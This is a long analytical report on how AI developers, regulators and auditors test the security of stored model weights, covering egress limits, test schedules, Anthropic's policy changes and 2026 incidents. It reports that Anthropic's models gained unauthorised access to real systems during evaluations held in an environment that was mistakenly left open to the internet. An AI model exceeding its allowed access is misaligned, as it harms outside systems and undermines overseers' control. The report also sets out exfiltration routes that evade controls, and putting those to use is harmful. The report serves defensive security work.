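| Employees' backgrounds | Every 13 months for the most sensitive jobs, rising to 18 for the least; also after warning signs or a move to a more sensitive job |
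| Agreements that staff sign to get access | Yearly |
| Suppliers | Continuously |
| Critical hardware, for signs of tampering | Before first use and "periodically thereafter" |
| The list of approved software | Left to the developer |
| Whether data can get out | Left to the developer |

The draft is most specific about staff and least specific about the test closest to an actual theft, in which a developer tries to get data out of its own enclave. A developer could run that test once every three years and still comply. This may change, since the draft is version 0.1. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the full standard on a US military baseline that includes FedRAMP's requirements for high-impact services, and FedRAMP already sets intervals for scans and penetration tests.

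They also list questions they have not settled, several of which concern testing:

- **How low to set the limit on outgoing data.** The answer depends on the size of the model and the attacker.
- **Who approves the buildings.** The developer's own security chief or site manager does so in the draft. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives real assurance compared with government approval, a fair question after the Pentagon's experience with defence contractors.
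- **How to test the filters on incoming data.** Attackers can hide harmful instructions in training data, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available filters do not stop sophisticated ones.

Their response to weak filters includes a useful event-triggered test. The developer records which version of the filter screened each piece of data, so that it can screen the old data again when a much better version appears.

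The draft lists security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI among its contributors, though this does not mean they endorse it. Their involvement makes the requirements more likely to be practical. But it also means that companies that would have to follow the standard are helping to write it, so outsiders should look closely at how the missing intervals are filled in.

### Calculating an egress limit

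The draft treats the egress limit as a last line of defence. Even if a thief gets past every other control unnoticed, the limit should make copying the weights take too long to be worthwhile.

Suppose a developer keeps a one-terabyte model in a building with a line that can carry 10 gigabits per second, and limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second. The time needed to copy a file of S bytes at R bits per second is:

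t = 8S/R

Copying the model takes about 9.3 days with the limit on (8 × 10¹² / 10⁷ = 800,000 seconds) and about 13 minutes with it off (800 seconds).

A design review can settle whether 10 megabits per second is a sensible limit. At about four bytes per token, this rate carries roughly 300,000 tokens of text per second, enough for about 6,000 people who each receive 50 tokens per second. A service that generates video would need far more. Thiergart and colleagues assume that a model is much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave, and they want other controls where that is not true. They also suggest reducing the output, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave.

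The reviewer should not rely on the 9.3-day figure alone, though. A thief could store each weight in four bits instead of 16, which would reduce the model's quality somewhat, and copy the smaller file in 2.3 days. A thief could also copy the full file at a tenth of the permitted rate and finish in 93 days. To detect such slow copying, the developer also has to track how much data goes to each destination over months. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want the limit combined with bandwidth accounting and analysis of traffic patterns.

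Suppose an engineer switches the limit off for a large backup and forgets to switch it back on. A monthly test would find the mistake after about 15 days on average, by which time a thief could have copied the model about 1,600 times. The developer needs software that checks the limit constantly and a fast response when the limit is off.

| How often software checks the limit | Response | Most a thief could copy first |
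|---|---|---|
| Every minute | The line closes automatically within five seconds | 81 gigabytes, or 8% of the model |
| Every minute | An engineer closes the line after ten minutes | 825 gigabytes, or 83% |
| Every 15 minutes | The line closes automatically within five seconds | The whole model |
| Monthly | Either | The whole model |

These are worst cases, in which the thief is ready when the limit fails and can use the line's full capacity. That would be an unlikely coincidence if the engineer made a mistake, but an insider who switched off the limit on purpose would choose when to do it.

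### Proving that the alarm works

The software that checks the limit can fail too. If it breaks as often as the access rule in the earlier example, it will be broken 21 percent of the time with yearly tests and 2 percent with monthly ones. If the limit also fails once every two years, independently of the software, the chance that it fails in a given year while the software is broken is about 11 percent with yearly software tests and 1 percent with monthly ones.

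Engineers should test the alarm on a spare line with the same equipment and settings as the real one but access only to dummy files, because lifting the limit on the real line would expose the weights. They lift the limit on the spare line, send random data to a machine the developer owns, and time how long the alert takes to arrive and the line takes to close. They test the limit itself on the real line by leaving it on and sending dummy data as fast as they can for one minute. At most 75 megabytes will get through if the limit works, compared with up to 75 gigabytes if it is missing.

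A better design can remove much of this work. If the only line out of the enclave uses equipment that physically cannot send more than 10 megabits per second, nobody can lift the limit by changing a setting. Testers can then concentrate on finding other ways out, such as a newly installed maintenance cable. They should repeat this search after any work on the network.

The draft itself allows another way for data to leave, because it requires developers to use encrypted drives to move anything too large for the egress limit. Somebody can carry a terabyte through a door in seconds, so a test of the limit should include an attempt to remove a drive of dummy data without the required approvals.

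### A test programme for six controls

The same approach works for other controls. RAND's 2024 benchmarks include monitoring of weight copies, approval by more than one person, limits on output and automatic alerts. The SL5 draft adds the approved-software list, and NIST's monitoring guidance covers closing the accounts of people who leave. Developers already use some of these controls. Anthropic lists bandwidth limits, control over the software on staff devices and two-party authorisation among its measures.

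Only the controls come from those documents. The design questions, tests, intervals and triggers in the table are inferences from how each control could fail, not published requirements.

| Control | What a design review can settle | Safe test | Suggested interval | Retest after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of copies | What counts as a copy, and where copies may be | Hide dummy weight files on a laptop, a backup and a research cluster, and see whether the search finds them | Search daily; hide files monthly | A new model, cluster or backup system |
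| Two-person authorisation | Which actions need a second person, and whether administrators can bypass the rule | Try to copy a dummy file alone, then with a second account of one's own, then with a false reason | Automatic attempts weekly; false reasons quarterly | A change to the login system, or use of an emergency override |
| Egress limit | Whether the limit is low enough and covers every way out | Send dummy data at full speed, and lift the limit on a spare line | Check every minute; test the alarm monthly | Network changes, or a model of a different size |
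| Approved-software list | Who can add programs, and whether an approved program can run unapproved code | Run a harmless unapproved program that tries to read a dummy file | Daily on a random machine; review the list quarterly | A software update, a new signing key, or a flaw in an approved program |
| Access removal when staff leave | Which accounts, keys and badges must stop working, and how soon | Record the departure of a fictitious employee, then keep trying to open a dummy file with their account | Compare accounts with staff records daily; run the test monthly | Layoffs, or a new personnel or login system |
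| Alerting | Which events cause an alert, and who must respond | Stage a theft of dummy files at night without warning the staff on duty | Send a test signal every few minutes; stage a theft monthly | A change to logs, alert rules or duty rosters |

A dummy file has to resemble real weights closely enough for the test to be fair. Testers can fill a file of the same size and format with random numbers, or use a model whose weights are already public. In either case, it would do no harm if the file leaks.

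#### Finding forgotten copies

All the other controls depend on the inventory, because the developer can't protect a copy it doesn't know about. In FAR.AI's *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a talk from May 2025, a leader of the SL5 Task Force said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights. In a 2026 guide, RAND tells developers to store weights on secure servers, not on local devices.

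A test could be misleading if its dummy files are too easy to find. A search that recognises weights by file name would find a dummy called "model-weights" but miss the same file under another name. Testers should rename some dummies, compress others and split a few into pieces. An encrypted copy is even harder to find because it looks like any other encrypted file of that size. If the search keeps missing such files, running it more often will not help, and the developer should make the weights harder to copy. At SL3, RAND wants authorised users to work with the weights only through software designed to prevent them from taking a copy.

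#### Closing accounts and approving requests

Suppose 200 people with access to a developer's systems leave each year, and the developer forgets to close 5 percent of their accounts, or ten a year. If someone compares the accounts with staff records every quarter, at least one forgotten account will be open about 63 percent of the time. With a daily comparison, this falls to about 1 percent. The comparison takes little effort once it is automatic, so there is no good reason to do it only quarterly.

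But the daily comparison only finds accounts that appear on its list, so the table adds a fictitious employee. This person should have everything a real employee has, including a badge, access keys for software and a session that is already open when they "leave". The open session matters because some systems check a user's status only at login.

For two-person authorisation, software can easily test whether the system refuses a request with only one approval, but not whether the second person reads the request before approving it. The developer can check this by occasionally submitting requests for dummy files with plausible but improper reasons. If approvers reject all of 20 such requests, the developer can be 95 percent confident that they approve no more than about 14 percent of similar ones. The two people could also conspire. NIST suggests that organisations consider rotating the duty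 to make this harder, and Thiergart and colleagues want at least one specially vetted custodian to take part in any operation on the weights.

#### Problems that the tests can cause

A tester's account for staging thefts would be useful to a real thief, so it should reach only dummy files and expire after each test. Staff who get alarms from staged thefts every month may also assume that a real theft is another test and respond slowly. The developer can reduce this risk by having staff complete the whole response, including closing the connection, before anyone tells them whether the theft was real.

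Staff can also learn to recognise tests, much as a scanning vendor might learn the card industry's test sites. If a staged theft always happens on the first Monday of the month with the same file, a fast response is weak evidence that staff would respond quickly to a real theft. Testers can choose random dates and use different files at no extra cost.

### What nobody can test directly

A developer that passes every test in the table has good evidence that its defenses work against mistakes, careless staff and ordinary criminals, but much weaker evidence that they work against the strongest states. No test team can match an SL5 attacker's resources, and nobody outside those states knows all their methods.

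RAND's 2024 report gives several reasons to expect estimates based on known attacks to be too low. States have developed new kinds of attack years or even decades before anyone else discovered them. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the major state operations they knew about never became public. Estimates based on cost can also mislead. It might cost $500,000 to buy or develop a way to break into computers through the Chrome browser, but a state that already has one pays little to use it again. RAND's experts rated eight of the report's 38 routes of attack as probably infeasible for SL3 attackers but feasible for states, so experience with criminals is little help in assessing those eight.

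Developers can still collect indirect evidence by giving testers something that a state could plausibly obtain and testing the defences behind it. Testers might start with an administrator's password, a device already connected inside the building, or details of a flaw that the developer has deliberately left unpatched on a copy of the system. If they still cannot get a dummy file out, the remaining defences would probably also hinder a state that had spent two years getting that far. RAND's SL3 measures similarly assume that attackers have unexpected access, so they require two independent layers of security.

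However, two layers can each test well without being independent. A state that has secretly altered a component used in both could get past both every time. Testers would not find this unless they thought to start a test with that component already under their control.

Design can provide a different kind of evidence, because some limits apply to attackers however skilled they are. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes buildings designed to run finished models at SL5. The design has three main elements:

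- Engineers divide the system into strictly separate parts, so that breaking into one does not give access to the rest.
- Data diodes let data travel in only one direction. In a typical optical diode, one end has a light source and the other has only a sensor, so there is nothing at the sensor's end that could send data back.
- Engineers use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design has a certain property, for the rules by which data crosses between parts.

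A proof covers every possible input, including attacks nobody has invented yet, which no number of failed break-in attempts can do. But it applies only to a mathematical description of the system. For example, a proof that Infineon's chips computed correct signatures would not have ruled out EUCLEAK. Engineers must also check that the finished building matches the design, for instance by opening a diode to confirm the light source is at one end only. They must repeat this inspection whenever someone replaces a part.

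RAND argues that developers can build such data centres now with proven technology, although it considered SL5 out of reach in 2024. The data centres would reach SL5 by limiting connections, keeping their software fixed and restricting physical access, so they do not suit most commercial or research work. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and wants detailed designs and prototypes as the next step. The case for them therefore rests on a design, with little experience of running one.

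Employees' trustworthiness is even harder to test. A background check can reveal debts or false statements, but a test with a dummy file can't show whether an engineer would hand over the weights if a foreign state threatened their family. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet people well enough for SL5 without government help. Their draft requires at least two authorised people to be present in the protected areas at all times, so that a thief would have to recruit or deceive a colleague.

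Governments could also help with testing. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings, which would give the country the option of protecting AI systems against even the most capable states. Such a programme could let government hackers attack a developer's dummy weights. They would imitate a hostile state far better than consultants could, but they would probably hold back their best methods, because using one in a test would reveal it to the developer.

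## Anthropic's commitments to test its own security

RAND's controls and the SL5 draft are voluntary, so how often anyone tests the security of stored model weights depends mainly on what the developer has promised. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published its promises in successive versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. The latest version no longer mentions some of the tests that earlier versions expected.

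From October 2024 to February 2026, the policy matched dangerous abilities to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of required protections. A model needed ASL-3 if, for example, it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. The security half of ASL-3 required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

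### An audit clause that asked for plans

The 2023 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* listed specific measures, including a security red team with continuing access to designs and code. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced that list with general criteria, including one on audits. Version 2.2 (2025) has the same audit criterion, which lists three checks.

Anthropic expected "independent validation" of its threat model, which describes who might attack and how. This validation tests the design of the security, because an outsider might notice an attack route that no control covers.

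It also expected "a sampling-based audit of the operating effectiveness of the defined controls", similar to the sampling in a SOC 2 Type 2 report. For example, an auditor might take a sample of requests for access to the weights and check that a second person approved each one. As with SOC 2, the audit covers only "defined" controls, meaning those the company has listed.

Anthropic expected periodic, independent and broadly scoped tests by well-known red-teamers who had done well in competitions. A broad scope lets testers move from a laptop to a supplier to the system that stores the weights, as an attacker would. The requirement for proven skill is stricter than the payment card industry's rules for penetration testers, but "periodic" could mean monthly or every three years.

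Critics objected that the clause committed Anthropic to very little. It begins "Develop plans to", and the three checks are only what Anthropic "expects" those plans to include. Under a literal reading, Anthropic could meet the criterion with a good plan and no completed audit.

This wording is defensible because nobody knew in 2024 exactly which protections later models would need, and a developer that committed to the wrong ones would waste effort. On the day a new control starts, it also has no history for an auditor to sample, so a plan may be all that a developer can show. The clause's weakness is that it set no date for carrying out the plan.

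Anthropic's experience with a different kind of test shows why deadlines are useful. Its first policy required it to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one round three days late. It extended the interval to six months, partly because the shorter one had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly. Short intervals have that drawback, but Anthropic could report a missed deadline only because its policy had set one, which a requirement for "periodic" tests would not have done.

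The same log contains a more detailed list of security plans from October 2024, all of which Anthropic labelled "non-binding". Anthropic intended to hire a range of outside testers to simulate sophisticated attacks, including attacks by insiders and through software suppliers. It also planned to audit its cloud systems regularly, test its physical security and plant fake model weights as traps.

The policy was firmer about what would happen if Anthropic could not show that it met ASL-3. Anthropic would restrict training and use of the model until it had adequate protections and, as a last resort, delete the weights. But the chief executive and another senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decided whether Anthropic had met the standard, and they had to re-approve the safeguards at least once a year.

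### The insiders that ASL-3 leaves out

The ASL-3 security standard covers attacks by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, politically motivated hackers, some employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes attacks by state programmes that target Anthropic specifically and by about ten non-state groups with state-level resources.

On 14 May 2025, shortly before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer had to stop the employees best placed to take the weights. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised" insiders. Version 2.2 excludes every "sophisticated" insider, which it defines as anyone, regardless of skill, who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

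RAND's SL3 does include employees with access, so a developer could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

Anthropic argued that the dangers behind ASL-3 did not justify protection against these insiders. In its main weapons scenario, many people use an unguarded model, and Anthropic thought a jailbreak (a way of talking a model out of its restrictions) was more likely than theft to lead to this. It added that few employees could steal the weights.

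The argument about jailbreaks is plausible, but the argument about numbers is weaker, because a single employee could sell or publish the weights and large numbers of people could then use them. Anthropic also narrowed the standard just before declaring that it had met it, which invites the suspicion that it would otherwise have failed. The public documents don't show whether it would have.

### What Anthropic had built and tested by May 2025

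Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, before determining whether the model required them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. These requirements should reduce the danger from some of the insiders the ASL-3 standard doesn't cover.

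Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights, but called these egress limits "preliminary". It expected "over time" to reach rates that would make it very difficult to copy the weights before someone noticed. Anthropic did not publish a rate, although the earlier calculation shows that the limits' effectiveness depends heavily on it.

The table separates what Anthropic said it had built from what it said somebody had checked.

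| Subject | What Anthropic reported in May 2025 | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Likely attackers and routes | Outsiders reviewed the list, and red-team exercises found gaps in the controls | Unnamed partners for the list; red team not identified |
| Initial design of the ASL-3 controls | Audits produced important suggestions for improvement | Unnamed outside auditors |
| General security | SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and other certificates | Outside auditors, with no statement that they examined stored weights |
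| Defences against break-ins | Continuing penetration tests and rewards for reported flaws, without dates or results | Unnamed outside experts |
| Two-party approval and egress limits | In place | No specific test reported |
| A sample of the ASL-3 controls in operation | No completed audit reported | Nobody |

The outside design audits led to improvements, but a design audit can easily miss cases in which a control does not apply. Anthropic wrote that it was working to reduce these "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls.

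An auditor could not yet have sampled a year of approvals in May 2025. By the middle of 2026, when that would have been possible, Anthropic had a different policy.

### The 2026 policy drops the audit clause

Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) for version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, contains neither the audit clause nor the duty to re-approve the ASL-3 safeguards each year. The first re-approval would have been due around May 2026.

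| Question | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What outside tests of weight security does it describe? | Plans for a sampling-based audit and periodic red-team tests | None |
| How often does Anthropic review its own safeguards? | At least yearly | In a public Risk Report every three to six months |
| What do outsiders review? | Whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, about once a year | The same, plus some Risk Reports |
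| What happens if protection falls short? | Anthropic restricts training and use, and deletes the weights as a last resort | Anthropic reports significant changes; it must delay work only in certain competitive situations |

Anthropic gives two reasons for the new approach. It found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models and now prefers to argue that the overall risk is acceptable. It also argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace of development. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the first policy had committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time.

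Neither reason explains why the audit clause had to be removed. The clause listed ways to check whichever controls Anthropic chose, without prescribing any itself, and auditing those controls would not have required anyone to pause.

The new policy has some advantages. Each Risk Report must describe the protections in place and discuss how effective they are. Anthropic must then keep the protections as described or disclose any noteworthy change. This informs outsiders more often than a yearly internal re-approval would. But outsiders review only some of the reports, and the rest rely on Anthropic's own account of its security.

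Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a model able to automate AI research, as the policy defines it, and the public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the policy, can also request a review. The reviewers receive a nearly complete report and have 30 days to comment on it publicly. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust approves their selection. These rules guard against a lenient review better than the ones that applied to Facebook's assessor or the card industry's scanning vendors.

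However, the reviewers assess a report, and Anthropic selects them for their knowledge of tests for dangerous AI abilities, not for their skill at breaking into networks. A reviewer could point out that a report gives no test results for the egress limit, but the policy does not call for the reviewer to test the limit.

Risk Reports also devote little space to the security of model weights. In one report of more than 100 pages, Anthropic gave the subject about two pages, divided between an overview and notable controls. That is too little space to list tests and exceptions for 100 controls one by one, as a SOC 2 Type 2 report would.

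### Published results for misuse filters, but not for weight security

Anthropic sets out its security goals in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as public targets rather than firm commitments. In its 19 October 2026 update, Anthropic said it aimed to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It had added physical security at data centres to the list. The public version does not give the full list, so outsiders can't calculate what share Anthropic completes.

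By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to have complete central records of its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders. This monitoring would be continuous and could cover the insiders whom ASL-3 excludes.

The roadmap also shows that Anthropic can publish detailed test results. Anthropic built an automated system to attack the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons, and compared it with outside experts competing for rewards. The system equalled or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations of eight test questions and three generations of filters. It needed 24 to 48 hours, whereas the reward programmes had taken weeks to months.

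This shows what Anthropic tested, over what period, and how the attackers did. The policy, the activation report and the roadmap contain nothing comparable for the weight store. Some secrecy is justified, because a list of successful attacks would help a thief. But Anthropic could publish the basic facts of a test, such as its date, the kind of attacker imitated and the result, without explaining how the testers got in.

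### Contractors' access to Mythos Preview

Two failures in 2026 provide some evidence of how quickly Anthropic discovers faults. Neither is known to have involved stolen weights.

In April, someone outside Anthropic told the company that contractors were misusing its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few people at companies that label data for Anthropic had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. They used it to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route was open for several weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two of them. Nobody took weights or reached customer data.

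Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, so nearly all of the delay came from detection. If the route was open for four weeks, a quarterly test on a random day would have had about a 31 percent chance of falling in that period. To catch the problem, the testers would also have needed to include the contractors' platforms and find the flaw. Continuous monitoring would have suited this case better, because software can compare what each key is used for with its owner's assigned work.

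The same platforms had a longer-lasting fault. Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters that it had not noticed earlier, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of that report. The filters prevent misuse and do not protect weights, but the gap is a clear example of a control that was missing in one place while the company believed it was working. An automatic test that sent a forbidden question through every platform each day could have found the gap much sooner.

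Anthropic disclosed the gap and revised an earlier risk rating in its second Risk Report, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) dates to 14 August. Regular reporting therefore led Anthropic to correct its published account, which a one-time certificate would not have done, though the earlier rating had already been public for months.

### Evaluations left open to the internet

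On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security evaluations. Anadolu Agency reported that the evaluations dated back to April. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic traced the incidents to an outside company's test environment, which should have been sealed but was connected to the internet by mistake.

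Anthropic began looking for such incidents in July because OpenAI had disclosed a similar problem. If the first fault arose in April, it went unnoticed for roughly two to four months before Anthropic found it.

A test that takes very little effort to run would probably have caught this fault, whereas a yearly audit would have been much too slow. Before each evaluation, software could try to reach an outside address from within the environment and stop the evaluation if the connection succeeded.

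Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If three runs out of thousands go wrong and reviewers examine 5 percent of the transcripts, they have about a 14 percent chance (1 − 0.95³) of drawing at least one of the three, and they must then recognise the problem.

Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to these incidents, since they happened in someone else's environment. That is a fair claim about its own network, but the version of ASL-3 in force in 2025 also required the company to document how models would meet the standard in partners' environments. Both failures in 2026 arose at outside companies, so a test limited to Anthropic's own systems would not have found them.

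Two incidents are also too few to judge Anthropic's testing as a whole, especially since faults that staff catch quickly rarely become public.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic now asks outside evaluators who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. It asks them to first have the model try to escape under close supervision, then monitor each run and stop it if the model goes beyond the agreed scope. For its own evaluations, Anthropic built software that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It also searched recent internal evaluations and found other incorrect settings that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

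These intervals are much shorter than "periodic" implies, so a change in the environment cannot easily go unchecked for long. The tests still depend on people acting on what the software finds. In a separate check of training exercises, Anthropic's reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

The August post also describes a security effort that began in early April, before the July disclosure. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their previous jobs. Among other changes, the company reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

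Both changes are relevant to the controls Anthropic announced in May 2025. In 2024, it planned to remove standing high-level access to the weights, and its activation report described limits on outgoing traffic and temporary approvals that required two people. Yet in April 2026, some accounts still had standing access to the surrounding systems, and at least some clusters apparently did not block outgoing traffic by default.

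The earlier controls did not necessarily fail, since an account may reach a server without being able to read the weights on it, and a cluster can limit the rate of outgoing traffic without blocking it. But outsiders can't tell from the published descriptions how much protection these controls gave in the intervening year. The audit of operating effectiveness that Anthropic once expected would have addressed that question directly.

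Anthropic also plans an independent review of the summer's incidents by the nonprofit METR. The review should help explain why the models acted as they did and why nobody noticed, but Anthropic does not describe it as a test of how securely it stores model weights. Anthropic has also committed to giving independent evaluators deeper, embedded access to its models and internal information. A policy proposal on how governments could support such access was due on 15 December 2026. The October roadmap does not specify whether these evaluators will test weight security.

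### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's two main competitors have made different promises. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI lists regular validation of its security controls by outside auditors among the safeguards for highly capable models. Like the similar clause Anthropic later dropped, this one sets no interval for the validation. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind assigns a RAND Security Level to each dangerous ability, with stricter levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. These levels define the attacker more clearly than OpenAI's wording does, but the framework sets no schedule for checking whether the company has reached them. Either company may have revised its terms since.

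## Laws and proposals for outside checks on AI developers

Anthropic could drop its audit clause in February 2026 because it had written the clause itself. A law would take that choice away from developers. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to require developers to describe their security, test it, or let an outsider audit it.

### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to provide adequate protection against cyberattacks for each model and the buildings and machines that house it. The Act doesn't define "adequate" or specify how often anyone must test the protection. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

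A voluntary code of practice fills in some of the detail, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. According to Brundage and colleagues, many had signed by January 2026, but Meta and the Chinese developers had not. Under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories commit to naming the kinds of attacker their security should stop, including insiders, and to putting suitable controls in place. An appendix lists ways to check those controls, such as outside reviews and red-team exercises. It sets no fixed interval for these checks, and developers may substitute other measures that achieve the same aim. Signatories must reassess their whole safety framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think it no longer works, but they do the reassessment themselves.

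The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, mainly to assess what a model can do rather than whether someone could steal it. Brundage and colleagues point out that the duty to use them applies only as far as a developer can find qualified evaluators.

In August 2026, the Commission requested information about security. A reply only describes security controls, so it can reveal that a control is missing but not that an existing one fails in practice. The Act also allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

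California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights, and to review it every year. They must also explain how they use outside assessors, but the law doesn't require them to commission a security audit. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework, which gives developers a reason to promise little in it.

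Under SB 53, theft of model weights does not by itself count as a "critical safety incident" unless it results in death or injury. A developer that discovered a theft with no known harm yet might therefore not have to report it. Under the EU code, by contrast, signatories should report a serious breach such as the theft of weights within five days of learning about it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also centres on published frameworks and incident reports. Illinois' SB 315 goes further by requiring yearly independent audits of developers from 2028. California's AB 1405, in the version the state Assembly passed in 2025, would require people who audit AI systems to register with the state and meet independence rules.

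The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement that nobody can enforce in court. The Associated Press reported that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026, and that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

| Instrument | Kind of check, and how often | Penalty or status |
|---|---|---|
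| EU AI Act and code of practice | Description of security; outside reviews and red-team exercises, with no fixed interval; self-assessment at least yearly | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million for breaking the Act |
| California SB 53 | Published description, reviewed yearly by the developer | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Published description | From January 2027, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
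| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audit | Audits start in 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No audit duty for developers; rules for auditors | The Assembly passed a version in 2025 |
| White House accord | Internal controls and an outside auditor | None, because the accord is voluntary |

Even a compulsory yearly audit may reveal little about how secure stored weights are, because the result depends on the standard the auditor applies. Brundage and colleagues note that existing AI regulations contain few substantive standards and mostly require a company to have some kind of safety and security policy. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own policy could therefore approve a badly chosen limit on outbound data.

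### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state how sure they are of each conclusion, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). These range from the lowest, where auditors rely mostly on what the company tells them, to the highest, where they assume the company might be trying to deceive them.

An AAL describes the strength of the evidence behind an auditor's conclusion, unlike RAND's Security Levels (SLs), which describe the strength of the attacker that the security can withstand. An auditor could therefore conclude at AAL-4, with very high confidence, that a weight store only reaches SL2.

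The table uses the example of a developer claiming that no employee acting alone can copy Model A's weights out of the weight store. The costs and durations come from the proposal, which describes the costs as very uncertain. The other two columns show how the levels apply to this claim.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors could do | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Read the access policy and ask staff who approves copies | A policy that nobody follows |
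| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Examine a sample of copy requests and try to copy a dummy file alone | A second store outside the sample |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Examine any system and monitor permissions continuously | Tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Inspect sites without notice, test hardware and use several independent teams | Methods of evasion that no auditor knows |

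In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 out of reach at the time, but thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

AAL-1 is of little use for checking weight security. It normally concerns one AI system, such as a chatbot, and the auditors depend heavily on the company's own statements. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company can protect its public service well while leaving its stored weights comparatively exposed. An AAL-1 audit, like a SOC 2 report, can therefore miss the systems where the weights are stored.

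Even at the higher levels, auditors have trouble proving that a company has no undeclared models or copies. They can confirm that the listed stores are secure, but someone may have taken the weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Under the proposal, auditors would account for how the company used its computing power, which could expose such models or copies, and employees who reported a hidden copy could receive a reward.

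### A finding with expiry conditions

Under the proposal, a finding stays valid only while its assumptions hold. Suppose auditors reach AAL-3 and confirm the claim about Model A on 1 March. They might attach the following example conditions, which are not part of the proposal.

| Assumption | How auditors check it | The finding lapses when |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy of the weights is in the store | Automated search every day; review of each new cluster | The search finds a copy elsewhere, or a team starts using a new cluster |
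| Copies can leave only through the approval software | Automated comparison of its version and settings | Either one changes before auditors have retested it |
| No account can skip the second approval | Automated check of permissions | An account gains that power, or someone uses the emergency override |
| Approvers refuse improper requests | Test with dummy files every six months | Approvers accept an improper request, or a test is overdue |
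| The automated checks are running | Test signal every hour | Auditors receive no signal for a day |

The conditions combine a periodic test of approvers' habits, which change slowly, with a review of each new cluster and automated monitoring of permissions.

Suppose a research team starts using a new cluster on 10 May. The finding lapses that day, although nobody has stolen anything or broken a rule. The auditors search the cluster for copies, test whether one person can export a file from it, and restore the finding on 24 May. A customer who looks up the finding on 15 May learns that the claim is under review. With a SOC 2 report, that customer would see a clean opinion about a period that had already ended.

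Frequent lapses have a cost, however. If the five conditions together fail ten times a year at random, and each review takes 14 days, the finding is suspended for this share of the year:

1 − e^(−10 × 14/365) ≈ 32 percent

With two-day reviews, the share falls to about 5 percent. Customers who see a finding suspended for a third of the year may start to ignore the suspensions, and the developer will press for looser conditions. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new review, and that auditors should avoid overreacting. Auditors could reduce the problem by testing new clusters before anyone uses them, which would require the developer to announce its plans.

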